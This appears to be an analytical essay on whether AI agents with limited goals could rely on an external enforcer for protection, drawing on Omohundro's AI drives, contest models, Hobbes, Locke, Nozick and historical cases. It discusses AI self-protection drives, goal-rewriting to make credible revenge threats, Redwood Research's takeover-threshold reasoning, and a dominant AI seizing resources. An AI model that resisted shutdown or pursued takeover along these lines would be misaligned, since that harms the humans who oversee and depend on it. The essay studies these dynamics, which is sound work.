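# External enforcers and property rights as substitutes for self-defense by AI agents with limited goals

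## Why an AI with limited goals might still need protection

An AI agent, a system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, may have goals so modest that they don't require great wealth or power. It may still have reason to gather both, because stronger agents could otherwise rob or destroy it. An external enforcer is a third party, such as a police force or court, that uses or threatens force to uphold rules between others. If one guaranteed the agent's safety and property, the agent would no longer need wealth and power to protect itself. Thomas Hobbes made a similar argument about people and the state in the seventeenth century. However, an enforcer strong enough to keep this guarantee may have to be the kind of dominant power that people feared in the first place.

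AI agents with limited goals are satiable, meaning that a limited amount of resources can achieve their goals fully, or almost fully. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes an AI whose goal is to have a grader give its work a high score. Developers could grant that score after every task using almost no resources, so seizing a data center would gain the AI very little. An expansionist agent, by contrast, always gains by acquiring more resources or power. For example, a robot built to win as many chess games as possible could always use more computing power to win another game.

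Satiable goals can still take a lot of resources to satisfy, because what counts as "limited" depends on the total available. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) makes this point about human societies. If the world economy grew fifty- to seventy-five-fold, 5% of its output would pay every person $40,000 a year, and a small fraction of output would almost fully satisfy many values that have diminishing returns.

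### Self-protection and acquisition

The chess robot example comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence in 2008, he argued that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One is self-protection. A goal-seeking system ranks possible futures by how well its goal fares in each. The chess robot wins no games in a future where someone has unplugged it, so preventing the unplugging becomes a subgoal. Nobody has to program in a fear of death, and the same reasoning applies to nearly any goal that requires the system to keep running. In a later essay, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro extended the reasoning to the robot's possessions, arguing that it has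 reason to harden its hardware, store its data in several places, and defend itself against intrusion and manipulation.

The drive to acquire resources is separate and rests on a different premise, that more resources usually make better outcomes possible. The chess robot could always use more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors. Omohundro expected such systems to get resources held by others "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder".

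If the robot instead aims to play just one decent game a day, a laptop and a power socket are enough, and more resources would not further that goal. The robot still has reason to protect itself, because without the laptop it cannot play. Satiable goals therefore weaken the drive to acquire resources but leave the drive to protect about as strong as before. However, protection itself takes resources, and may take a great many if the neighbors are strong. Gathering resources for protection, rather than because the goals themselves need them, is called defensive accumulation.

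Two philosophers have used decision theory to test the general claim, and their results are more modest than Omohundro's. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but concludes that the idea may predict little, because ranking an agent's options by power often requires knowing its goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even an agent with randomly selected desires leans toward choices that leave less to chance and toward keeping the desires it has. Neither result establishes what share of its resources a satiable agent would devote to defense, which depends on who else is around.

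Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, replied that an AI which might lose a fight with humanity will compare cooperation with the prospects of aggression, and that cooperation looks better if the AI's demand for resources is easily satiated. In Redwood Research's rough model, an AI whose preferences all take few resources to satisfy would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success exceeded the satisfaction on offer (say 99% of the maximum) times its confidence that developers will keep providing it. That threshold is 99% if the AI is fully confident and about 59% if it is 60% confident. A satiable agent's restraint therefore depends on how secure its supply is, and a rival who might steal the supply lowers the threshold just as a developer who might break a promise does.

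It is also unclear whether such agents would exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI with many preferences is insatiable as a whole if even one of them is insatiable. They say a single goal would be enough if the AI could never be certain of having achieved it, or wanted to defend it forever. What follows assumes that satiable agents exist.

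### The cost of self-defense

Economists who study theft and war use contest success functions, formulas that turn the resources each side commits into a chance of winning or a share of the prize. The simplest is

share kept = g / (g + G)

where g is the defender's guard and G is the attacker's force. To keep 90% of its property against a force of 10, an agent needs a guard of 90, since 90/(90 + 10) = 0.9. Against a force of 20 it needs 180. The agent's own needs appear nowhere in the calculation. If its goals take 5 units of resources, it must hold eighteen times that amount in guards, and thirty-six times once the rival doubles in strength. The cost of defense follows the rival's strength and not the agent's needs.

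This also holds for the more general version of the formula, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, which raises both sides' resources to a power γ that represents the technology of conflict. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) sets out its main property: multiplying both sides' resources by the same number leaves the odds unchanged. For a given γ and given odds, the guard needed is therefore a fixed multiple of the attacker's force. With γ = 2, a guard of 30 has a 90% chance of holding against a force of 10, while with γ = ½ the same chance requires a guard of 810. In both cases, a rival twice as strong doubles the guard needed.

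The agent could stockpile instead, though that is also a form of accumulation. If it needs 45 units and holds 450, it can lose nine tenths and still have enough. It could also threaten revenge. In a 2008 conference talk, Omohundro credited Shulman with observing that an agent can rewrite its goals to value retribution for its own sake, then show the new goals to possible attackers. The threat is credible because the agent would now prefer to carry it out. But it would still need the means to hurt a stronger rival after an attack, which again takes more resources the stronger the rival is.

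The example depends heavily, however, on taking the rival's force as given. Suppose instead that an attack uses up the force, and that the rival attacks only when it would gain more than it uses up. If the agent holds 50 units and has a guard of g, an attack with force G brings in 50 × G/(g + G) and uses up G. Once the guard reaches 50, every attack is a net loss, however strong the rival. The guard the agent needs then depends on the value of what there is to steal, which may be small for a satiable agent. *Swords or Plowshares?* (Grossman and Kim, 1995) analyzes a related possibility, an equilibrium in which nobody spends anything on offensive weapons and property is fully secure. The figure of 90 therefore applies to a harsher case, in which the rival's force survives the attack for use elsewhere or the rival attacks to remove a possible competitor. An expansionist AI that had built up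 its strength for other reasons would fit this case.

### Moving the guard to an enforcer

Ten satiable agents would need 900 units of guard in total if each defended itself against the rival of strength 10. But if the rival can attack only one agent at a time, and the guard can reach that agent in time, they can share a single guard of 90 units, each contributing 9. Under the proposal, the agents become protected agents, which rely on an enforcer in this way instead of their own defenses. This frees at least four fifths of the resources each would have used to defend itself, and nine tenths in this example.

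The saving depends on the assumption that there is only one rival and that it must divide its force to attack several agents at once. If it splits its force among the ten, the guard can split in the same proportion and the saving remains. If there are ten such rivals, or if one can strike all ten agents at full strength simultaneously, as might be possible with a software attack that takes no extra effort to repeat, the shared guard must be 900 again and sharing saves nothing.

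Someone must also collect the 9 units from each agent. If one agent withholds its contribution, the guard falls to 81 and everyone keeps 89% of their property instead of 90%. That agent saves 9 units and loses only one percent of its property, so each agent is tempted to let the others contribute. In the model in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Boyce and Bruner, 2009), players left to themselves contribute nothing to shared protection. A king who funds it with a tax can end the conflict altogether, but an enforcer of this kind needs the power to tax as well as to fight.

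The enforcer still holds 90 units, so the accumulation has moved to it from the protected agents. The total is smaller, but it is all concentrated in the enforcer, which is nine times as strong as the strongest rival and has to double its strength when that rival doubles.

An enforcer can use this strength to deter attacks by making them unprofitable. *Make us a king* (Grossman 2002) models a society in which people choose to be producers or predators. When predators are moderately effective (a value of 1 for the model's parameter) and everyone guards only their own property, half the people become predators, producers spend half their resources on guarding, and everyone consumes a quarter of what they would in a society without theft. A state that compels producers to guard very slightly more makes predation unprofitable, so nobody becomes a predator and consumption roughly doubles. No producer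 would do the extra guarding alone, because the deterrence benefits everyone.

An enforcer can also punish thieves and compensate victims after a theft. Punishment makes a life of stealing less attractive, though, as Grossman notes, it does not make stealing any harder. Compensation is especially appealing for satiable AIs, because an agent that needs 5 units and promptly gets them back has lost almost nothing, whereas a person may mind the burglary itself. But the agent must survive to be compensated, and the thief must have something the enforcer can seize.

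Alternatively, the enforcer can stop rivals from arming. At the 90% level, each unit of force that a rival never acquires reduces the guard needed by nine units, so this method requires by far the least force. It is also the most intrusive. Bostrom and colleagues mention two ways of doing it for dangerous technologies: central control of the technology, or monitoring that catches any move to use it destructively. They were concerned with humanity's survival rather than AI agents' property, but here too the enforcer has to know what everyone is building, probably including the agents it protects.

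### How the enforcer could become the problem

The objection that the protector must itself become the dominant expansionist power has three forms, and an arrangement may avoid one but not the others.

Under the simple formula, the enforcer must add nine units of force for every unit that an expansionist rival adds. If the rival grows without limit, the enforcer must too, even if it has no ambitions of its own. Arms control would prevent this, since an enforcer whose rival is held at 10 units never needs more than 90. But the enforcer must already be strong enough to impose the limit, and must notice in time if someone breaks it.

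An enforcer can also turn on those it protects. If ten agents each keep a guard of 10 and the enforcer has 90, an agent defending itself alone would keep 10% of its property. All ten together, if they could combine, would keep about 53%. Konrad and Skaperdas (2006), in *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State*, see protection as different from other services because soldiers and police can take more from the people they guard than bandits could. In one of their examples, a ruler provides perfect security against bandits, yet the peasants' income falls from 1/4 to 4/27 of what each could produce. Having a choice of protectors doesn't help much in their model, because rival lords fight over territory instead of competing on price, and the fighting uses up the savings from collective protection.

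Grossman is somewhat more hopeful. His self-interested king stops short of taking everything, because overtaxed producers would turn to predation. At the parameter value of 1 used above, his equations imply that guarding absorbs 71% of a producer's resources, the ruling elite takes 17% and the producer keeps 12%, about half of what it would have under anarchy. The king leaves producers better off only when predators are roughly three times as effective. Grossman's producers always want more consumption, but a satiable AI might find 12% ample, and it would lose nothing if a ruler took everything above its needs. However, Grossman's producers are protected by their ability to become predators, and an agent that has given up its means of force in exchange for protection may not have that option.

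Finally, the enforcer can seize what nobody owns yet. Expropriation means taking property without the owner's consent or adequate payment, so a rule against it doesn't cover unowned things. Omohundro pointed out that most resources are in space and that whoever reaches a region first can keep others out. Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate of 10^18 to 10^20 reachable stars. An enforcer could respect every existing property right and still come to own nearly everything. A satiable agent has no use for the stars itself, but it has a stake in who gets them. If an expansionist rival claimed them, holding it back would require a far larger enforcer. If the enforcer claimed them, it would no longer depend on contributions from those it protects.

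## The state as protector: Hobbes, Locke and Nozick

### Hobbes's argument from modest bounds

Hobbes discusses defensive accumulation in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651). He imagines people living without any government. Some enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their own security requires, while others would gladly stay "within modest bounds". He argues that the modest people cannot survive for long by only defending themselves, so they too must increase their power over others, and we ought to allow them to. His modest people correspond to satiable agents and his conquerors to expansionist ones.

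Hobbes starts from the claim that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others. Everyone therefore has some hope of getting what they want by force. Whoever plants a field or builds a house can expect others to band together and take it, and the new owners then face the same danger from the next group. Hobbes thinks the most reasonable precaution is "anticipation", which means overpowering anyone who might become a threat before they attack.

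This goes further than keeping a guard. Someone who waits while a conqueror absorbs the neighbors will later face the neighbors' strength as well. If the rival of 10 from the earlier example takes over four neighbors as strong as itself, a guard of 90 protects only 64% of an agent's property instead of 90%. Hobbes also thinks a state of war can exist without any actual fighting. He compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. People who have no assurance of peace must prepare for war even if no attack ever comes.

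They could try to escape by agreeing to leave each other alone. In chapter 14, Hobbes derives a rule that each person should give up the right to take whatever they like, provided that others do so too, since anyone who disarms alone becomes prey. But in chapter 17 he warns that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", and rejects several weaker arrangements. A small alliance fails because a few extra men on the other side can decide the outcome. No fixed number of allies is enough, since the number needed depends on the enemy. A large alliance whose members each follow their own judgment fails because they disagree about how to use their strength. If they accept a single command for one war, they fall out once they no longer have a common enemy.

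Hobbes's solution is a permanent common power. Each person promises all the others to give up the right of governing himself to one man or one assembly, and to treat this sovereign's decisions as his own. The sovereign gets everyone's combined strength and promises nothing in return. Hobbes argues that if a subject accused the sovereign of breaking a promise, no judge would have authority over both, and they would have to settle the dispute by force. The sovereign also commands the army, raises taxes, settles disputes and decides who owns what, so subjects hold property rights against each other but never against the sovereign.

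A sovereign can also come to power by conquest, when the losers promise obedience in exchange for their lives. Hobbes gives the conqueror the same rights as a ruler whom people choose, because people submit out of fear in both cases. Conquest is relevant to AI agents because the equality Hobbes starts from might not hold among them. An AI so strong that no combination of the others could threaten it would have no reason to join an agreement among equals, but the others would still have reason to submit to it. Their protector would then be the expansionist agent they had feared, and its rule would be legitimate by Hobbes's standards.

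### Why Hobbes rejected a limited sovereign

Chapter 29 of *Leviathan* contains Hobbes's main arguments against an obvious remedy, which is to protect people with a sovereign that must itself obey rules. The most general is a regress argument. If laws bind the sovereign, someone must judge whether it has broken them and have the power to punish it. That judge is then the real sovereign and needs a judge in turn, and so on without end.

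Hobbes's other arguments are more practical. If subjects own property that the sovereign may not touch, the sovereign will struggle to raise money before a war, and will eventually have to take it by force or perish. If an assembly controls taxation, one man commands the army, and laws need the consent of both and of a third body, the country is really three factions, which may fail to agree when agreement is most needed. A king who accepts limits also gives foreign rivals a chance to act against him. Hobbes's example is the English barons, who had gained too much power under an earlier king and later rebelled against King John with French support.

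Hobbes's prediction about divided government has not held up well. The United States has partly separated control of taxation, military command and legislation since 1789, and has had one civil war. The regress argument is harder to dismiss, but it assumes that each judge must answer to a higher one. Two bodies can each have the power to punish the other, and different bodies can have the final say on different questions. The regress does show that a rule binds a protector only if somebody has the strength to enforce it.

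### Locke's lion

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that an absolute ruler is worse than no ruler at all. He was arguing mainly against Robert Filmer, a defender of the divine right of kings, but his objection applies at least as well to Hobbes. Locke accepted in section 13 that people need a government because they are bad judges in their own cases. But he pointed out that absolute monarchs "are but men", so a monarch who answers to nobody is still judging his own case, with a multitude under his command.

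In section 93, Locke writes that people who accept an absolute ruler take care to avoid the harm that polecats and foxes might do them, yet think it safe to be devoured by lions. He adds in section 137 that someone exposed to the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 is much worse off than someone exposed to the arbitrary power of 100,000 single men. The contest formula leads to the same conclusion. An agent with a guard of 9 keeps half its property against another agent with a guard of 9, but only 9% against a protector that has collected 90.

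One possible answer is that a ruler needs his subjects alive and well. In chapter 19 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that a monarch's riches, power and honor come only from those of his subjects, so no king can be rich or secure if his people are poor and weak. The economist Mancur Olson later made a similar argument about a "stationary bandit", a robber who settles in one place and finds that taxing people pays better than plundering them. But this protects subjects only to the extent that the ruler needs them, as a king needs peasants to grow his food and fill his army. A satiable AI that uses a little computing power for its own purposes may produce nothing that a stronger AI could not produce with fewer resources. Its hardware would then be worth more to the ruler than its cooperation.

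Hobbes has a better answer at the end of chapter 20. Anyone who finds the sovereign's power too great and wants to reduce it must submit to a still greater power that can do so. Locke gave this role to the people, who may resist a government that betrays their trust. His reply works if the people keep enough strength to win and can act together. Human populations have sometimes managed this, partly because a ruler's soldiers and tax collectors are also people and can refuse orders. A protector made up of AI systems that operated its own weapons might never face such a refusal. The protected agents would then have to supply all of the opposing strength themselves.

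### Nozick's dominant agency

In Hobbes and Locke, people set up a state on purpose. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), tried to show that a state could arise without anyone intending it and without violating anyone's rights. He was answering the anarchist's charge that "the state itself is intrinsically immoral", a line from the book quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*.

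Nozick begins with Locke's state of nature, in which each person may punish wrongdoers and demand compensation from them. Neighbors form groups whose members all answer any member's call for help. This soon becomes tiresome, because everyone is always on call and a quarrelsome member can summon the rest for no good reason. Some people therefore start businesses that sell protection, with paid staff and a procedure for deciding whether a client's complaint is justified. Several of these agencies may work in the same area. Eventually a client of one accuses a client of another, and the agencies disagree about who is right.

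If two protective agencies fight and one usually wins, the loser's clients leave and join the winner. If each agency wins near its own base, clients move or switch until each agency has a territory to itself. If the agencies are evenly matched, they agree to send their disputes to a common court to avoid more costly battles. Nozick argues that in each case, nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system that judges disputes and enforces the results.

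The market for protection behaves this way because a protector's value, unlike a car's, depends mainly on how strong it is compared with its rivals. Suppose that each client pays for one unit of force, and that one agency has 60 clients and another has 40. By the contest formula, the larger agency wins 60% of their disputes. If ten clients switch to it for that reason, it wins 70%, which gives the remaining 30 a stronger reason to leave.

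If ten satiable agents each picked the safest protector available, they would together create a dominant power, even though nobody wanted to rule anyone and even if all ten would have preferred several protectors of equal strength.

The dominant agency is not yet a state, because some independents still enforce their own rights. Nozick argues that it may stop them from punishing its clients by procedures that it considers unreliable. Everyone has this right, but only the dominant agency is strong enough to exercise it against everyone else. It thereby becomes what he calls an ultraminimal state, which has a monopoly on force (apart from immediate self-defense) but protects only paying clients. The independents can no longer defend themselves properly against those clients, so the agency owes them compensation. The cheapest way to provide it is to protect them from its clients, at least where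 they can't afford to buy protection. Once the agency does this, it protects everyone in its territory and counts as a minimal state.

Critics have objected to almost all of Nozick's argument. Even a common court may not lead to a single agency, since two companies that use the same arbitrator are still two companies. Murray Rothbard, in *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, a chapter of his book *The Ethics of Liberty*, objected that no existing state began in this way and that Nozick's principles would justify a much larger state than the minimal one. If an agency may forbid whatever it considers too risky, as long as it pays compensation, it can forbid almost anything. A dominant AI could use the same reasoning to justify shutting down any computer it did not control.

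Lind, in *The Failure of Nozick's Invisible-Hand Justification of the Political State*, distinguishes two purposes in Nozick's account, to justify the state and to explain it. The early steps help explain the state because they describe what self-interested clients and agencies would probably do. The final step is weaker as an explanation because the agency protects the independents out of moral duty, and an agency that cared only about its own interests would not protect them. A satiable agent can therefore treat the rise of a dominant protector as fairly plausible, at least if clients can switch agencies freely, but it has much less reason to expect the protector to look after agents that cannot pay.

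### Protectors that fight over their subjects

In Nozick's account, clients can leave a protective agency that fails them. In the version of their model published in 2012, Konrad and Skaperdas analyze the opposite case, in which people cannot choose their protector.

The model begins with peasants and bandits. Each peasant has one unit of resources to divide between farming and guarding the crop. In the simplest case, a peasant who spends a share x on guarding keeps that same share of the crop, so his income is

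x(1 − x)

which is highest when x is ½. He grows half of what he could, loses half of that to bandits, and has ¼ left. People move between the two occupations until both pay the same, which happens when half the population are bandits.

Konrad and Skaperdas then assume that shared protection is more efficient than private guarding. In their main example, if each peasant contributes z to support guards, everyone's protection rises by the square root of z, so contributing 1/16 each gives as much protection as spending ¼ each on private guarding. Peasants could organize this themselves and would be better off than under anarchy, although each is tempted to leave the work to others and their communities stay small.

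Alternatively, a ruler can hire the guards and charge for the service. Peasants cannot rely on his promise of a low price, because he commands the guards and can take whatever the peasants cannot physically withhold. How much they can withhold depends on how much they spend on guarding their own crops. If they can resist him as well as they can resist bandits, they still spend half their resources on guarding and still end up with ¼. With the bandits gone, the equations imply that total output rises from 25% to 40% of its maximum, leaving aside the cost of the ruler's elite troops, but the whole gain goes to the ruler. In the harsher example from the previous section, where the ruler is harder to resist than bandits and peasants' incomes fall to 4/27, they increase their private guarding from half of their resources to two thirds.

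Such profits attract competitors, so in the next version of the model anyone can become a lord. Each lord hires guards to keep out bandits and warriors to hold off other lords, and his share of the peasants depends on his share of the warriors. Since peasants cannot move, a lord gains nothing by lowering his price, so he and his rivals hire more warriors instead. New lords keep entering until a lord earns little more than a peasant, and peasants, guards, warriors and lords all have incomes of about ¼. Total income equals output, so output must have fallen back to roughly its level under anarchy, with the armies consuming what shared protection had saved.

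Self-governing communities do even worse when there are lords. In Konrad and Skaperdas's example, a community's members must spend half their resources on war with outsiders if there are two lords, and nine tenths if there are ten. In both cases they end up poorer than the lords' subjects. Konrad and Skaperdas don't claim that this holds under all assumptions, though they found no example in which self-government survived. They also leave out modern representative institutions, and rulers in their model cannot build a reputation for restraint.

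AI agents are more like clients than peasants if they can move. Rival protectors may waste resources fighting over an AI that depends on particular hardware. An AI that can copy itself to another data center can leave a bad protector, which reduces this waste. But mobile agents may all move to the strongest protector, as in Nozick's story, so mobility also makes a single dominant protector more likely.

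### How much self-defense remains

Hobbes noticed that people under a government still arm themselves for journeys and lock their doors at night. He also held that nobody can give up the right to resist someone who tries to kill them. That right is of little use without the means to resist, and the ten agents from the previous section show how much it might take to have them.

Each agent had contributed 9 units to a shared guard of 90, which kept 90% of their property safe from a rival of 10. Now suppose that the protector turns on them. If they have no guard of their own, the contest formula gives them 0/(0 + 90), so they keep nothing. If they jointly keep another 90 units, they hold on to half. The cost rises steeply from there:

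| Share kept if the protector attacks | Joint guard the agents need | Cost to each agent, including its contribution of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 9 |
| 50% | 90 | 18 |
| 75% | 270 | 36 |
| 90% | 810 | 90 |

An agent defending itself alone against the original rival also spent 90. The protector therefore saves the agents nothing if they want to be as safe from it as they were from the rival, but it saves them four fifths if half that safety is enough.

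A satiable agent may be satisfied with keeping half of its property. An agent that needs 5 units could own 10, and would then require 23 units in total, including the 5 spare ones. The spare property helps only if the formula describes how the two sides divide the property, rather than the agent's chance of losing all of it.

The agents would need less if attacking used up the protector's force, as in the more hopeful case above. Ten agents that own 5 units each have 50 together, so a joint guard of 50 would make every attack a net loss. This would take 14 units per agent. But a police force already stationed among the agents could probably seize their property without losing much of its strength.

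So far the agents' guard has been in addition to the protector's 90 units, but they could instead split the original 90 with the protector. If each side held 45 units, the agents would keep 90% against the rival if everyone fought together, and half against the protector. If the agents held 81 units and the protector 9, they would keep 90% against either one, and 81% even if the two attacked together. Each agent would still contribute only 9 units in total. On these numbers, pooling can cut the resources each agent needs for self-defense by nine tenths without creating a protector that could rob everyone.

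However, the agents must now do most of the fighting, and do it together. An agent that faced the protector alone, with 8.1 units against 9, would keep only 47%. The protector would also be too weak to stop two or three agents from robbing another unless the rest came to help. Hobbes would say that these agents have made their own assembly the sovereign, and that it will break up as soon as they disagree about whom to defend. They would also again have to answer every member's call for help, the inconvenience that led Nozick's neighbors to hire professionals.

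## States that relied on another's protection: Athens's allies, Costa Rica and Ukraine

In 478 BC a group of Greek cities chose Athens to lead their defense against Persia. They pooled their forces much as in the last example above, with most members keeping their own ships. Within a few decades Athens ruled nearly all of them. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has stayed independent with the help of other countries in the Americas. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in 1994 in return for promises from the United States, Britain and Russia, and Russia later invaded it.

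These cases are evidence about how protection works and fails among states, and they apply to AI agents only by analogy. States can't move or copy themselves, and they have populations that can resist an occupier. Three cases also can't show how often protection succeeds. Counts of all the states that have disappeared since 1816 are a better guide to that.

### Athens and its paying allies

Thucydides, in *History of the Peloponnesian War*, gives the main ancient account of how this alliance, now called the Delian League, became an Athenian empire. Greece had just beaten off two Persian invasions, and the allies wanted to attack Persia. They disliked the Spartan commander, Pausanias, so they chose Athens to lead them instead. The Athenians decided which cities would supply ships and which would pay. Thucydides puts the first year's payments at 460 talents, though historians working from later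 inscriptions estimate about half that. The treasury was on the island of Delos, where the allies, still independent, voted on policy in a common congress.

Most of the cities that owed ships soon preferred to pay instead. The allies in Plutarch's *Life of Cimon*, written some five centuries later, closely resemble satiable agents. Once the Persians had gone, they saw no need for war and wanted to farm their land in comfort. Other Athenian generals prosecuted those who failed to serve, but Cimon let them stay at home if they sent money or empty ships. He used the money to keep Athenian crews constantly training at sea, one after another, which made the Athenians, in Plutarch's phrase, "lords of their own paymasters".

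Thucydides blames the allies themselves. Their money built up the Athenian fleet, and whenever an ally rebelled, it had neither the equipment nor the experience to fight.

The earlier split, in which ten agents held 81 units of guard and their protector held 9, suggests why each city's decision to send money instead of serving could seem harmless. Suppose one of ten such allies does this, and the protector uses the money to buy the same 8.1 units for itself. The total guard is still 90, so everyone is as safe from the original enemy as before, but the share that the ten together could keep from the protector falls from 90% to 81%. Once five allies have switched, it is 45%. An ally that still had its 8.1 units and rebelled alone would then keep 14%, compared with 47% at the start, and one that had switched would keep nothing. Only the ally that switches is relieved of military service, but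 all ten become less safe from the protector.

Naxos tried to leave the Delian League in about 471 BC, and the Athenians besieged it until it gave in. Thucydides calls it the first allied city that Athens subjugated contrary to the agreement, and says that Athens then did the same to the others one by one. Most of the revolts began when allies failed to pay tribute or supply ships, or refused to serve.

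Meanwhile the League was winning its war. At the river Eurymedon, the Athenians and their allies beat the Persians on land and at sea on the same day and destroyed 200 Phoenician warships. The allies now needed less protection from Persia, but nobody could make Athens reduce its fleet, least of all the allies who had paid for it.

Thasos rebelled in 465 BC after a quarrel with Athens over trading posts on the mainland opposite and a mine that the Thasians owned. Athens was supposed to protect Thasian property but wanted it for itself. Locke's complaint about people who escape foxes only to be eaten by a lion applies here. The Thasians asked Sparta to invade Athenian territory, but the Spartans were busy with a revolt at home. Thasos surrendered in the third year of the siege. According to Thucydides, it had to tear down its walls, hand over its ships, pay tribute and give up both the mine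 and its mainland possessions.

In 454 BC the Athenians moved the alliance's treasury from Delos to Athens, officially to keep it safe from the Persians. Plutarch's *Life of Pericles* describes the argument that followed over spending the money on temples and statues. Critics of Pericles, the city's leading politician, called this tyranny, since the allies had been forced to contribute the money for a war. Pericles replied that the allies supplied only money, not horses, ships or soldiers. He said that as long as the Athenians kept the Persians away, the money was theirs once paid and they owed nobody an account of it.

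His reply treats protection as a service sold at a fixed price, but Athens set that price and could use force against allies who refused to pay it. In Konrad and Skaperdas's model, the ruler keeps whatever his subjects pay beyond the cost of protection. Athens paid for the buildings with the same kind of surplus.

From 454/3 BC, the Athenians recorded on stone the sixtieth of each ally's payment that they gave to the goddess Athena. Attic Inscriptions Online's *Athenian Tribute List, 454/3 BC* records 300 drachmas for Thasos and 3,000 for the island of Aegina, which imply payments of 3 talents and 30 talents. A city that wanted only to farm may have found this tolerable, since the Persians stayed away, but it had no say in what it paid and could not leave the alliance.

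Mytilene, on the island of Lesbos, was one of the few cities that kept their fleets. In 428 BC its envoys asked the Spartans for help. In the speech that Thucydides gives them, they say the allies had failed to unite against Athens because too many had votes. They add that Athens had led the stronger cities against the weaker ones first, which left the strong without friends when their own turn came. They say Mytilene had stayed free partly because Athens feared its navy might join Sparta's. They argue that the only sure basis for an alliance is the two sides' equal fear of each other.

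The envoys wanted Spartan ships and had reason to make Athens look bad, but their account agrees with the rest of Thucydides's story. It also shows that a state's own weapons may not be enough to protect it. Mytilene's navy had protected it for about fifty years, but the Athenians crushed its revolt the year after the envoys spoke, because almost all its possible partners had disarmed by then.

### Costa Rica without an army

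Costa Ricans gave up their army because they feared it, not because they trusted a foreign protector. José Figueres won a short civil war in 1948, and on December 1 his junta abolished the military and handed over the main barracks for use as a museum. The constitution of 1949 made the ban permanent, though the country kept a civil guard for internal security. The Tico Times' *No Army in Costa Rica* (2025) quotes Gonzalo Chanto, a veteran of the civil war, who remembers the old army as very aggressive and says it manipulated people during elections. Figueres had raised his own force to take power, and dissolving the army removed the most likely source of a coup against him.

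Exiles opposed to Figueres invaded from Nicaragua nine days later. The Organization of American States (OAS), a regional body that most countries in the Americas had just founded, intervened. MIT's *Cascon Case NCR*, a summary in a database of conflicts, records this as the first phase of a dispute that broke out again when Figueres returned to the presidency and fell out with the Nicaraguan dictator Anastasio Somoza García.

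The second invasion came in January 1955, within hours of an appeal by Figueres to the OAS. According to Time's *COSTA RICA*, exiles landed from two planes at a town 40 miles from the Nicaraguan border, and several hundred more crossed on foot and in small boats. The OAS sent investigators from five nations, while bank clerks and teachers in the capital put on volunteer reserve uniforms. Planes from Nicaragua fired on at least 11 villages, according to Wikipedia's *Calderonista invasion of Costa Rica*. The OAS announced that Nicaragua was backing the rebels, and Nicaragua ended its support. The United States sold Costa Rica four fighter planes.

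After eleven days of fighting, most of the invaders retreated into a buffer zone that the OAS had set up along the border. Time's *Costa Rica Attack That Failed* called this the first effective military use of the Rio Treaty of 1947, which obliges every member to help any other that comes under attack. The planes, the public finding and the Costa Rican volunteers all came within two weeks, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Costa Rica also had some defense of its own, since it could call up thousands of people who had recently fought in a civil war, and its opponent, a small army of exiles, was much easier to fight than the rival in the earlier examples.

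The United States could have taken over Costa Rica far more easily than Nicaragua could. In *The Return of Conquest*, the political scientist Tanisha Fazal (2022) offers an explanation for American restraint in general. By the time Woodrow Wilson became president in 1913, the United States had finished its conquests, including its westward expansion across Native American land, and had no clear ambition for more. After 1945 its leaders saw a ban on conquest as a way to keep the world stable. Trade also gave countries access to one another's resources without the burden of occupation.

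This restraint applied to territory but not to governments. In 1954, a few months before the invasion of Costa Rica, the CIA had helped to overthrow the elected government of Guatemala. Figueres was an anticommunist and gave Washington little reason to do the same to him. Costa Rica was therefore protected by an expansionist power that already had the land it wanted and was content with Costa Rica's politics. Satiable AI agents could hope for a protector in the same position, but they would depend on its preferences as much as on its promises.

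### The Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory, although Moscow kept control of the missiles' launch codes. On December 5, 1994, Ukraine, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the *Memorandum on Security Assurances in Connection with Ukraine's Accession to the Treaty* (1994), usually called the Budapest Memorandum. Ukraine joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a country without nuclear weapons and sent the warheads to Russia.

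In return, the other three reaffirmed six commitments, listed in Blinken OSA Archivum's *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum*. They would respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, would not threaten or use force against it except in self-defense, and would not use economic pressure to subordinate it to their own interests. They also would not use nuclear weapons against it, would consult if questions arose about these commitments, and would ask the UN Security Council to act at once if Ukraine became a victim of aggression.

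The last commitment applied only to aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used", as Wikipedia's *Budapest Memorandum on Security Assurances* quotes it. Even then, the signatories only had to ask the UN Security Council to act, and Russia, Britain and the United States can each veto its decisions. None of them had to send troops or weapons. Most of the commitments repeated ones Ukraine already had under the UN Charter and a 1975 European agreement. The English text calls them "assurances" and the UN's French translation calls them *garanties*, but neither word creates a duty to fight. The members of the Rio Treaty, in contrast, had accepted a duty to help.

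Russia signed another treaty in 2003 that settled its border with Ukraine in detail. In March 2014 Russia, one of the memorandum's guarantors, broke it by annexing Crimea. Ukraine registered the memorandum with the UN that October. In February 2022 Russia invaded the rest of the country, and later that year it declared four more regions annexed.

Britain and the United States did not break a promise by staying out of the fighting, and they did more than the memorandum required by sending weapons and imposing sanctions. Fazal contrasts their response with that of the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. Russia is much stronger than Iraq was, and it has nuclear weapons. She thinks saving Ukraine is probably not worth a third world war, and that the weak response to the seizure of Crimea probably encouraged Vladimir Putin to go further.

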